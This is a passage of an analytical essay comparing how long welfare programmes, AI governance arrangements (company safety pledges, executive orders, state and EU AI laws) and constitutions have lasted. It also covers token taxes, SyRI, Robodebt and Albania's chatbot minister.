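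Under the Weimar Republic, pensions rose to about three times their pre-war amount. In 1932 Franz von Papen's government halved the basic part of the pension. The Nazi government then abolished that part, which left the lowest-paid workers with little more than half of what the republic had paid. In 1934 the Nazis also put a single "leader" in place of the board on which workers and employers had sat. They later stopped paying pensions to Jews they deported.

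After the Second World War, the Soviet zone merged the old insurance funds into one scheme, while the western zones kept the regional offices. In 1957 West Germany raised workers' pensions by more than 60% and tied them to current wages, so a pension replaced earnings instead of topping them up. East Germans joined this system after reunification. *German Pension Policies*, by Rüb and Lamping, argues that a series of small reforms since then, including a higher retirement age and support for private pensions, has changed the scheme's internal logic without a single radical break.

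The Committee on Economic Security concluded that social insurance is no more stable than the government or the finances of the country that runs it. This is partly right. Social insurance has outlived several of the governments that ran it, but the value of the pension has depended heavily on who was in power and what they could afford. All of those governments needed workers, so this history cannot show how pensions would fare under a government that did not.

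### Programmes that create their own defenders

The Social Democrats, who had opposed Bismarck's law, soon opened offices that helped workers claim their pensions, and they campaigned for larger ones. Pierson (1996) argues in *The New Politics of the Welfare State* that large programmes generally acquire defenders in this way. A benefit cut takes money from people who notice at once, while the savings are spread thinly over all taxpayers. Voters also react more strongly to losses than to gains. By the late 1980s the main American pensioners' organisation had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300.

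Pay-as-you-go pensions, in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners, have an additional protection. A government that switched to private savings would have to ask one generation to pay twice, for its parents' pensions and for its own.

Pierson tested his argument on the governments of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, who both wanted to shrink the welfare state. British social security payments rose from 11.7% of GDP in 1980 to 12.2% in 1990, while American ones went from 10.9% to 10.8% over much the same period. Unemployment can push spending up even while benefits get worse, so he also examined each programme. Thatcher's government sold about 1.5 million council homes to their tenants, who gained from the deal. It cut the state earnings-related pension, but Parliament had created that only in 1975, so few people had built up much of a claim. Reagan cut unemployment insurance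 and cash aid for poor families in his first year, but no member of Congress would sponsor his later plan to hand cash aid and food stamps over to the states.

Other governments might have done much the same in the 1980s. Podestà (2018), in *Was Pierson right?*, compared Britain and the United States with weighted combinations of other countries to estimate what would have happened without Thatcher and Reagan. He found that neither leader had substantially altered the welfare state. This is good evidence that the two leaders made little difference, but his method would not show whether benefits were getting worse everywhere. Other researchers have measured how much of a worker's wage the benefits replaced and found larger cuts than Pierson did.

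Voters may also be more forgiving than Pierson thought. *Dismantling the Welfare State? after Twenty-five years* (Jensen, Wenzelburger and Zohlnhöfer, 2019) reports that several studies found voters did not systematically punish parties that had cut benefits. Politicians still mostly act as if voters would punish them, and they hide or delay their cuts. That fear protects benefits even if it is exaggerated, but the protection could weaken if a party cut benefits openly and still won the next election.

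The sociologists Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza put more weight on public opinion as a whole, arguing in *Why Welfare States Persist* (2007) that rich democracies keep spending on welfare because their citizens still want it. In 2015 Nate Breznau redid the analysis in one of their earlier articles and found that the result depended on how the statistical model handled differences between types of welfare state. The claim that public support makes open attacks on popular programmes risky seems safer than the claim that it determines how much a country spends.

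### Programmes that shrank

English parishes had supported the poor out of a local property tax since Elizabethan times. In 1832 Parliament gave the vote to many middle-class men, who paid this tax, but to few of the labourers who might need relief. Two years later it passed the Poor Law Amendment Act, which aimed to deny relief to able-bodied people unless they entered a workhouse, where conditions were meant to be worse than those of the poorest labourer outside. Spending on relief fell from about £6.3 million in 1834 to £4 million in 1837, partly because good harvests made bread cheaper. Many local officials went on helping people in their own homes, and the Poor Law remained in force until 1948. The people who lost most from the 1834 Act could not vote against it, which fits Pierson's argument fairly well.

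Cash aid to poor American families is a harder case, because the recipients could vote. In August 1996, a few months after Pierson's article appeared, Congress replaced the old programme with grants to the states, work requirements and a five-year limit on federally funded aid. The old programme reached 68 of every 100 poor families with children in 1996, and its replacement reached about 21 in 2020, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research group. Congress had fixed the main grant at about $16.5 billion a year with no adjustment for inflation, so by 2024 inflation had halved its value without a vote to cut it.

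Pierson thought that programmes for the poor were no more vulnerable than programmes for everybody. The 1996 welfare reform only partly contradicts him, because food stamps and Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) both grew in the following decades. So did the earned income tax credit, which goes only to people with earnings. American aid thus shifted towards people with jobs, which would be the wrong direction if jobs became scarce.

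The cuts of 2025 and 2026 mostly follow the pattern of hiding or delaying the loss. In July 2025 Congress cut planned federal spending over ten years by roughly $900 billion for Medicaid and nearly $190 billion for food stamps. It left Social Security pensions alone and gave older people a new tax deduction. States do not have to apply the new Medicaid work requirement until January 2027, two months after the midterm elections. Most adults it covers will then have to spend 80 hours a month on work, training or similar activity, with exemptions, including one for places with very high unemployment.

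The British government took winter fuel payments away from most pensioners in 2024 and restored them for most of those pensioners a year later. In 2025 it also dropped a plan to tighten disability benefits after its own MPs rebelled. But in April 2026 it roughly halved the extra payment for most new claimants who are too ill to work, while protecting existing recipients. People who will fall ill next year don't know it yet, so they have no reason to join a protest. The same would be true of workers whom AI has not yet displaced.

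### Alaska's oil dividend

Since 1982 Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children, out of a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue. Nobody has to work for it or prove need. By Pierson's reasoning the dividend should be very safe, because almost every voter receives it and would notice a cut. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government.

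But the oil price fell after 2014, and Alaska, which has no income tax, ran short of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, reducing it from just over $2,000 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature has to approve the dividend annually like any other spending, even though a formula in state law sets its size. Since then the legislature has usually paid less than the formula. In 2025 it paid $1,000, when the formula would have given nearly four times as much. The first dividend was also $1,000, but inflation has since cut the value of that sum by more than two-thirds.

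The fund has done much better than the dividend. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, so politicians who needed money took it from the dividend. Alaskans also had reason to accept smaller dividends, because the alternatives were an income tax or worse schools. The dividend shows that a payment not tied to work can last more than forty years, but also that nearly universal support may not protect its size.

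### When wages no longer pay for benefits

The invented country described earlier collected more tax after AI arrived because it managed to tax companies. A safety net in such a country could still run short if its money came mainly from a payroll tax. Suppose the tax takes 15% of wages and just covers pensions and unemployment benefits. If AI then makes the country richer, but wages shrink and more people need help, the tax no longer covers those benefits.

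| | Before AI | Wages fall to 30% of income | Wages fall to 10% of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 450 | 200 |
| Income from capital | 400 | 1,050 | 1,800 |
| Payroll tax at 15% | 90 | 67.5 | 30 |
| Cost of benefits | 90 | 120 | 210 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 52.5 | 180 |
| Tax on capital income that would fill it | none | 5% | 10% |

In the middle column, the government could still close the gap by raising the payroll tax to about 27%, but that would give employers another reason to replace people with AI. In the last column, the tax would have to exceed 100% of wages.

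Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

maximum share = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of GDP in the first column to 26% in the second and 9.5% in the third, where benefits cost 10.5%. Reaching even 9.5% would require taxing every wage at about 95%.

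An extra tax of 5% or 10% on capital income would be affordable for a country that had grown so much richer. But if half of that income moved abroad, the rates would have to double. A tax on consumption is harder to avoid, though people living on benefits would pay part of it from those benefits. The government could also tax AI services directly. If sales of AI came to 300 in the middle column, a 3% tax would raise 9, about a sixth of the shortfall, and covering all of it would take a 17.5% tax.

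### Taxing tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the tokens that language models read and write. A customer's government would add a percentage to the price of the tokens. Because the tax depends on where the customer is, countries without AI companies could collect it too. The firms that rent out computing power would check the developers' token counts against their own records. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods do not work reliably yet, and that a firm running an open model on its own machines could avoid the tax.

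The proposed tax would also apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay nothing on the tokens it used, even though making up for lost taxes on workers is one of the main reasons for the proposal. The token tax would have to work alongside a broader tax on what such companies sell.

Critics doubt that tokens are the right thing to tax. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), questions whether anyone could identify a single token for tax purposes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) argues that a tax on revenue would work better, because a token count does not track the value AI produces and a provider can redefine what counts as a token.

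These objections apply most strongly to a fixed charge per token. The investor Mark Cuban has suggested a charge of just under 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. That would be about 5% of the price if a million tokens cost $10, but about 500% if the price fell to 10 cents. A charge set as a percentage of the price avoids this problem, but it is close to an ordinary sales tax, for which the tax office mostly needs accurate invoices.

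*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill of August 2026 under which large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was more. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%, and the money would create jobs in areas such as construction and care. Tying the rates to unemployment partly answers the objection that mass job losses have not happened. But official unemployment figures leave out people who have given up looking for work, so labour's share of national income might be a better trigger.

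Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The Trusted Professional reports that a federal fund would hold the shares and that he expects the fund to make yearly payments to Americans. Alaska's experience suggests that Congress would have to protect the payments as well as the fund.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) see an advantage in taxes because the US Senate can pass them by a simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation. Congress used the same procedure to cut Medicaid in 2025, and a later majority could use it to repeal an AI tax just as easily. Senate rules do not allow changes to Social Security through reconciliation.

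### Which programmes are most likely to last

Safety nets seem most likely to survive when a cut would quickly hurt people who vote and know whom to blame. Labourers in 1834 could not vote, and Britain's future claimants in 2026 did not know they would lose anything. Rules that keep a payment going unless politicians act also help a great deal. Social Security pensions rise with prices automatically and do not need a yearly vote. The American grant for poor families does not rise automatically with prices, and Alaska's dividend does need a yearly vote.

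Savings and universal coverage have been less reliable safeguards. Germany's insurance system lost most of its reserve but survived because workers kept paying in, while Alaska's dividend shrank even though nearly everyone received it.

Pensions have also been safe because people feel they have earned them by working. AI could weaken this protection by leaving many young people without steady work. Current pensioners would keep their claims, but these young people would not build up any, and the system could slowly stop serving most of the population without anyone cutting it. The votes of those left out might eventually force a change. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that votes lose their influence once governments stop needing people's work, the change would have to come early.

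Germany's pension insurance already lets people earn pension claims outside paid work. It has long given credit for illness and military service, and it later added unemployment and raising children. A government could extend these credits to years in which people could not find a job because of AI. It would have to pay for them out of general taxes, which already cover roughly a quarter of German pension spending.

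## How AI-era arrangements have fared so far

Pension schemes have had over a century to gain defenders, but most arrangements for governing AI began in 2023 or later, and several have already ended. The table covers thirteen of these arrangements and three cases of automated administration. Ages of those still in existence are as of 3 December 2026.

| Arrangement | Start | End or main change | Main cause | Lifetime |
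|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI as a nonprofit only | 11 Dec 2015 | 11 Mar 2019 | Need for investors' money | 1,186 days |
| OpenAI with a cap on investors' returns | 11 Mar 2019 | 28 Oct 2025 | Need for more money | 2,423 days |
| OpenAI as a public benefit corporation | 28 Oct 2025 | None | | 401 days so far |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | 5 Jul 2023 | 17 May 2024 | Its leaders resigned | 317 days |
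| Anthropic's pledge to pause | 19 Sep 2023 | 24 Feb 2026 | Competition and weak regulation, by its own account | 889 days |
| White House accord | 29 Sep 2026 | None | | 65 days so far |
| Biden's executive order on AI | 30 Oct 2023 | 20 Jan 2025 | New president | 448 days |
| UK AI Safety Institute | 2 Nov 2023 | 14 Feb 2025: new name and aims | New government's priorities | 470 days |
| US AI Safety Institute | 1 Nov 2023 | 3 Jun 2025: new name and aims | New president's priorities | 580 days |
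| Colorado's AI Act | 17 May 2024 | 14 May 2026 | Industry objections and pending lawsuits | 727 days |
| EU AI Act | 1 Aug 2024 | 27 Jul 2026: later start for high-risk duties | Late technical standards, worries about competitiveness | 854 days so far |
| California's SB 53 | 29 Sep 2025 | None | | 430 days so far |
| New York's RAISE Act | Dec 2025 | None | | About 350 days so far |
| SyRI (Netherlands) | 1 Jan 2014 | 5 Feb 2020 | Court ruling | 2,226 days |
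| Robodebt (Australia) | Jul 2015 | Nov 2019 | Legal challenge | About 1,600 days |
| Diella, Albania's AI minister | 12 Sep 2025 | None | | 447 days so far |

### What became of company promises

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy described levels of dangerous capability and the protections a model would need at each. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The original wording was a little more tentative: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

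Version 3.0 dropped the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. It now publishes a roadmap for its safety work and regular risk reports.

The policy has lasted longer than the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four earlier versions, and Anthropic had issued three later ones by 26 May 2026, so the latest four appeared within 91 days. Frequent revision lets a company correct rules that turn out to be useless, but outsiders can't rely on a particular clause for long.

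Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word when it gave up its commitment to pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider all such commitments worthless. That goes too far, because procedural promises, such as appointing an officer to oversee the policy, lasted through every version up to 2.2. But those promises were far easier for the company to keep than a commitment to pause.

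GovAI traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to AI companies' own safety frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers write the framework themselves and can change it if they publish the change and their reasons within thirty days. The law does not require them to commit to pausing development.

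OpenAI has changed its structure twice since it began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest investors. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control, but it abandoned that part of the plan five months later, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. The company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the board, but investors' returns are no longer capped.

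A smaller OpenAI promise ended within a year. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team to find ways for people to control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's two leaders left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power, and OpenAI moved the team's remaining members to other groups.

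The newest promise is the one-page White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported the event as an invitation to companies to police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

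A company's public promise about internal audits could acquire some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating several AI companies, can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice if it misleads consumers in a way that matters to them. It is uncertain whether a promise about internal audits would qualify.

### Executive orders and safety institutes

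President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda he revoked together, on subjects from the census to Arctic drilling. Such a long and varied list suggests that the order ended largely because Biden had signed it.

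Some executive acts last longer. Biden's order had amended a 2015 order in which President Obama declared a national emergency over cyberattacks, and that emergency was still in effect in March 2025, after almost ten years and three changes of president. Some of Biden's AI policy also survived the revocation. In April 2025, Trump's budget office told federal agencies to keep their chief AI officers and to test uses of AI that could seriously affect people, which were both similar to the earlier rules.

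The British and American AI safety institutes were renamed but kept much of their work, including testing advanced models. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, which paid more attention to crime and national security and none to bias or freedom of speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that national security had for too long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Neither institute had its own statute at the time, so officials could change its aims without the legislature's approval.

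### Statutes that changed before they took effect

The EU AI Act takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine those developers in August 2026. The Act's longest list of duties covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to December 2027. High-risk systems built into products now have until August 2028.

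Colorado's 2024 Act would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The legislature first moved the starting date from February to June 2026. On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original Act, but no court had ruled by the time it was replaced, after 727 days in which it never took effect.

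Both retreats came shortly before the duties would have begun, and Pierson's account of welfare cuts suggests why a statute is vulnerable at that point. Companies can already see what compliance will cost, but the people the law would protect have not yet received any protection that they would notice losing. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the EU had a practical reason for delay, because the technical standards companies needed were late.

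The federal government has also put pressure on state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as invalid where it conflicted with federal rules. By the end of November 2026, these efforts had not led to a court ruling against any state AI law.

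Political pressure can stop a state AI bill without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that an AI transparency bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Connecticut's governor, however, signed a broad AI law even though a technology trade group had asked for a veto. Illinois also has an AI law, SB 315.

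Congress could still override the states. The proposed FRONTIER Act would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including outside audits, but one of its sponsors proposed in November to let stronger state laws stand. Democrats won both houses that month, though Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is still unclear what form any federal effort would take. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected to another proposal that would suspend state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

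### Pledges, executive acts and statutes compared

Dividing the number of endings by the total years of existence, as Daepp and colleagues did for companies, gives a rough comparison. The second row includes the two institutes' time under their new names.

| Kind of arrangement | Endings | Total years lived | Endings per year lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises and structures | 4 | 14.5 | 0.28 |
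| Executive acts and institutes | 3 | 7.4 | 0.41 |
| Statutes | 1 | 6.5 | 0.15 |

Statutes have the lowest rate of endings, but the ranking depends on what counts as an ending. If a change of name and aims does not qualify, the rate for executive acts falls to 0.14, slightly below that for statutes. Counting the EU's postponement as an ending doubles the rate for statutes to 0.31, which is higher than the rate for company promises.

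The samples are also very small. Even if the four statutes were a random sample with a constant hazard, the 95% confidence interval for their rate would run from 0.004 to 0.86. The interval for company promises and structures would run from about 0.08 to 0.71, so the figures alone are not enough to conclude that statutes last longer.

How each arrangement ended is better evidence of its durability. Anthropic dropped its pledge by publishing a new document, and Trump revoked Biden's order with only a signature. The European Commission had to propose postponing the high-risk duties and then get both the European Parliament and the member states to agree. The process took about eight months and left the rest of the Act largely in place. Statutes were harder to get rid of, though Colorado shows that a determined legislature can still do it.

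### SyRI and Robodebt

Automated administration has a longer record, and two of its best-known systems lasted longer than most of the rules in the table. The Dutch government's SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined official records, including those on work, taxes, benefits and debts, to identify people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods and did not tell residents when it flagged them. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

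The idea behind SyRI continued in a wider law on data sharing between public bodies, which the Dutch Senate approved in 2024 and critics call "Super SyRI".

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Claimants reported their earnings every two weeks, but tax records showed only a yearly total, so the software spread that total evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next six months. The software would assign her A$1,000 for every two weeks of the year, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 in earnings while on benefits. She would owe money unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

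Individual claimants won appeals against debts based on averaged income from 2017. The department did not challenge those decisions in a higher court, so it avoided a ruling that would have affected everyone. In November 2019, facing a test case, the government conceded that averaged income alone could not justify a debt. It eventually agreed to refund or cancel about A$1.7 billion in debts claimed from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that it would need new legislation.

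Both systems are relevant to how long automated government can go on doing harm, although neither resembled a modern language model and Robodebt's central calculation was a simple division. An agency can start using software without persuading anyone outside, and the people the software hurts are scattered and often poor, so years may pass before somebody brings the right case. In both countries, when somebody did, the courts were able to stop the system or force the government to give it up.

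### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot that had been helping people use the government's website. He wanted Diella to take over public procurement and rid it of corruption. A year later Diella had no ministry, staff or budget, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Prosecutors had also charged the director of the agency that runs Diella in an investigation into rigged tenders, though they had found no sign that anyone had used Diella to rig them.

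Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that mention Diella, the virtual minister. The court rejected the request in October 2026 and published its reasons in November. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the judges found Diella was a software platform without legal personality and had never joined the cabinet. They did not rule on the merits of the opposition's claims, because the decrees set no general rule for the court to review and the members had no standing to argue that the president had exceeded his powers. Two judges dissented, arguing that only a human can be a minister.

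The majority did limit what the government could do next, ruling that AI cannot create, transfer or replace a public power and that the official who holds the power remains responsible for what the software does. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that public bodies must also be able to suspend a system if somebody may have manipulated its data.

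Rama has continued with the project, and in November he announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to the original plan, people would be able to check the whole process by hand. Diella has kept its title for over a year without doing the job that came with it. If it eventually helps to award contracts, it will legally be a tool that officials use.

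### How much the short record can tell us

Nine of the arrangements for governing AI began before December 2024, early enough that they could have turned two by now. Five of them ended or changed their aims before turning two, though Colorado's Act was only three days short. If the institutes' new names do not count as changes of aim, the number falls to three. That is still a third of the group, whereas only about 7% of national constitutions end before the age of two.

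But these nine arrangements are well known, some of them because they failed. A company that keeps a promise to let a government test its models attracts little attention. If ten such promises had also lasted two years, including them would lower the share of arrangements that ended early from five in nine to five in nineteen.

Other failures have no clear date. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that were to last until regulation covered roughly the same issues. No obvious event marks their end, and it is hard to tell how much they still influence anyone. Proposals that never took effect are also missing from the record. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which only 131 were enacted.

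Comparing these young arrangements with the US Constitution or German pensions would be unfair, because people remember those institutions for having survived. France's first written constitution dates from September 1791 and lasted less time than Biden's order, because the monarchy it provided for fell the following August. The National Industrial Recovery Act, a centrepiece of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, lasted 710 days before the Supreme Court struck it down in 1935. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress created a year after that Act, still regulates American stock markets, though nobody in 1936 could have been sure that it would last.

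Among the surviving arrangements in the table, the EU AI Act has about a 23% chance of ending in the next year and the White House accord about 46%, according to Laplace's rule, which Ord applies to institutions whose risk is unknown. These figures mostly reflect how little anyone can infer from such short track records, and they don't account for what we know about how hard each arrangement is to change.

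Even allowing for these biases, the record supports a modest conclusion about why arrangements ended. Presidents, legislators, judges and company boards brought about every ending in the table, using powers that existed before modern AI, and no ending came from an AI system that had gained power of its own. Older institutions could still decide what happened to the newer ones, at a time when governments and companies depended heavily on human work.

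It will soon be possible to compare a pledge directly with a statute. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the accord's signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers, probably including several of the same companies, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's attorney general can take a company to court for ignoring the Act, while a company that misses the accord's deadline risks bad publicity and perhaps the president's displeasure.

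## What durability means for the design of governance

A rule that ends early has not necessarily failed. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every law and constitution, good or bad, should end after nineteen years. Madison disagreed, and their exchange is still useful to anyone deciding how long an AI rule should last.

### Whether laws should expire

Jefferson started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that each generation may use it but cannot burden the next with its debts or its laws. He first imagined a generation whose members all turned 21 on the same day and all died 34 years later. They could bind themselves for 34 years at 21, but for only one year at 54.

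Real generations overlap, so Jefferson used a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon. He calculated from it that in a society with a constant number of births each year, half of the people over 21 alive on any given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to nineteen years. By then, most adults living under a law would have had no say in it, and enforcing it would be "an act of force and not of right".

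The term depends on how long people live, and at modern life expectancies it would be well over thirty years. If a government kept models of its founders and counted them as members of society, the term would never run out.

Jefferson argued that although the living can repeal a law they dislike, repeal is much harder than letting the law lapse, because voters are unequally represented, factions capture legislatures, and bribery corrupts legislators.

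In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that a constitution replaced so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Each revision would create new factions, and a society that failed to agree in time might have no government at all. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would expire with them, so property would lose value as the expiry date approached. Madison also thought some debts, such as money borrowed to repel an invader, benefit people not yet born. He saw no way to avoid these problems except to treat silence as consent to existing laws and constitutions. Even so, he liked Jefferson's principle as a warning against leaving unfair burdens to successors.

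Elkins and colleagues mostly agree with Madison. Parties and central banks take time to develop around a set of rules, and citizens take time to learn what the rules require. France is one of the few countries that have remained stable democracies while periodically replacing their constitutions. Elkins and colleagues also report that countries with constitutions older than 17 years received about four times as much foreign investment a year as other countries. But rich, peaceful countries both attract investors and keep their constitutions, and Elkins and colleagues do not claim a causal link between a constitution's age and investment.

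Jefferson's point about repeal is stronger if AI gives the people who benefit from a law better ways to defend it. Madison's point about gaps is also stronger, because someone with capable AI could do a great deal in the weeks between one law and the next.

### What long-lived constitutions have in common

Elkins and colleagues think that most constitutions end because a leader wants to do something the constitution forbids. The leader can back down, amend the text or get rid of it. A constitution should therefore last longer if other people are ready to defend it, or if it is easy to adapt. The table gives their main estimates, after allowing for wars, coups and other risks.

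| Feature | Difference in the yearly risk of ending |
|---|---|
| Amendment easier than usual, compared with harder than usual | About 80% lower |
| Courts can review laws against the constitution | 43% lower |
| The longest text, compared with the shortest | 74% lower |
| Ratification by the public or an elected convention | 41% higher in the least democratic countries, but lower in democracies |

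The first row compares constitutions one standard deviation (a typical distance) above and below the average for ease of amendment. Those that were easier to amend had a 70% chance of reaching age fifty, compared with 13% for those that were harder to amend. The effect of court review is smaller but still large. A 43% lower risk would raise an average constitution's chance of lasting another thirty years from 34% to 54%.

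Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, link flexibility, specificity and inclusion to longer-lasting constitutions. The finding on specificity was a surprise, because the original research team had expected detailed texts to get in leaders' way and be replaced sooner. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that people who can agree on details probably trust one another, and that a text full of promises gives powerful groups a reason to defend it.

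That explanation also shows why the association may not be causal. If trust between politicians produces constitutions that are both detailed and durable, adding detail will not create the trust. A review essay, *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), adds that causation can run in both directions and that political culture is hard to quantify. Greece, for example, requires a general election between the two parliamentary stages of an amendment to give the people a say. But Greeks vote on other issues, so the election mostly adds delay.

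Ginsburg and Melton themselves came to doubt the importance of formal rules. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they found that how often a country had amended its previous constitution predicted constitutional change better than its amendment rule did. This finding is about amendment, not survival, but it weakens the evidence in the first row of the table, which relies on a measure built from formal rules.

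Norway has the second-oldest national constitution still in force. One parliament proposes an amendment, and a parliament elected later must pass it by two-thirds. Norwegians have made 316 amendments since 1814, including ones that extended the vote, reduced the king's power and, in 1851, lifted a ban on Jews entering the country. The procedure is easy, but no amendment may change the constitution's "spirit". The Dutch constitution is harder to amend, but 148 of its articles leave matters to ordinary law, according to Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *The Netherlands Constitution*. Copying either arrangement would not guarantee the same durability elsewhere, and the oldest constitution still in force, the American one, is very hard to amend.

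A constitution that is easy to amend can also survive in name while losing its limits on power. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election, so he replaced it in 1937. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their constitutions amended so they could run again. Elkins and colleagues count the first case as a death and the others as survivals, although in every case the limit failed to restrain the president. A rule meant to restrain powerful people should therefore be harder to change than Norway's voting age.

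### Rules for sharing a meadow

In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel forbade its people to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Villagers still followed the rule more than four centuries later. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom included Törbel in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of how communities manage pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water. She found eight principles behind the arrangements that lasted:

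- clear boundaries around the resource and the people who may use it;
- rules that suit local conditions and ask more of those who benefit more;
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect;
- monitors who are users or answer to them;
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated or serious offences;
- quick and cheap ways of settling disputes;
- freedom from outside governments to make their own rules;
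- for large systems, several layers of organisation.

Ostrom also examined communities that had failed, and none of the clear failures met more than three of her eight design principles. This makes her evidence better than a list of famous survivors, though she chose the cases herself.

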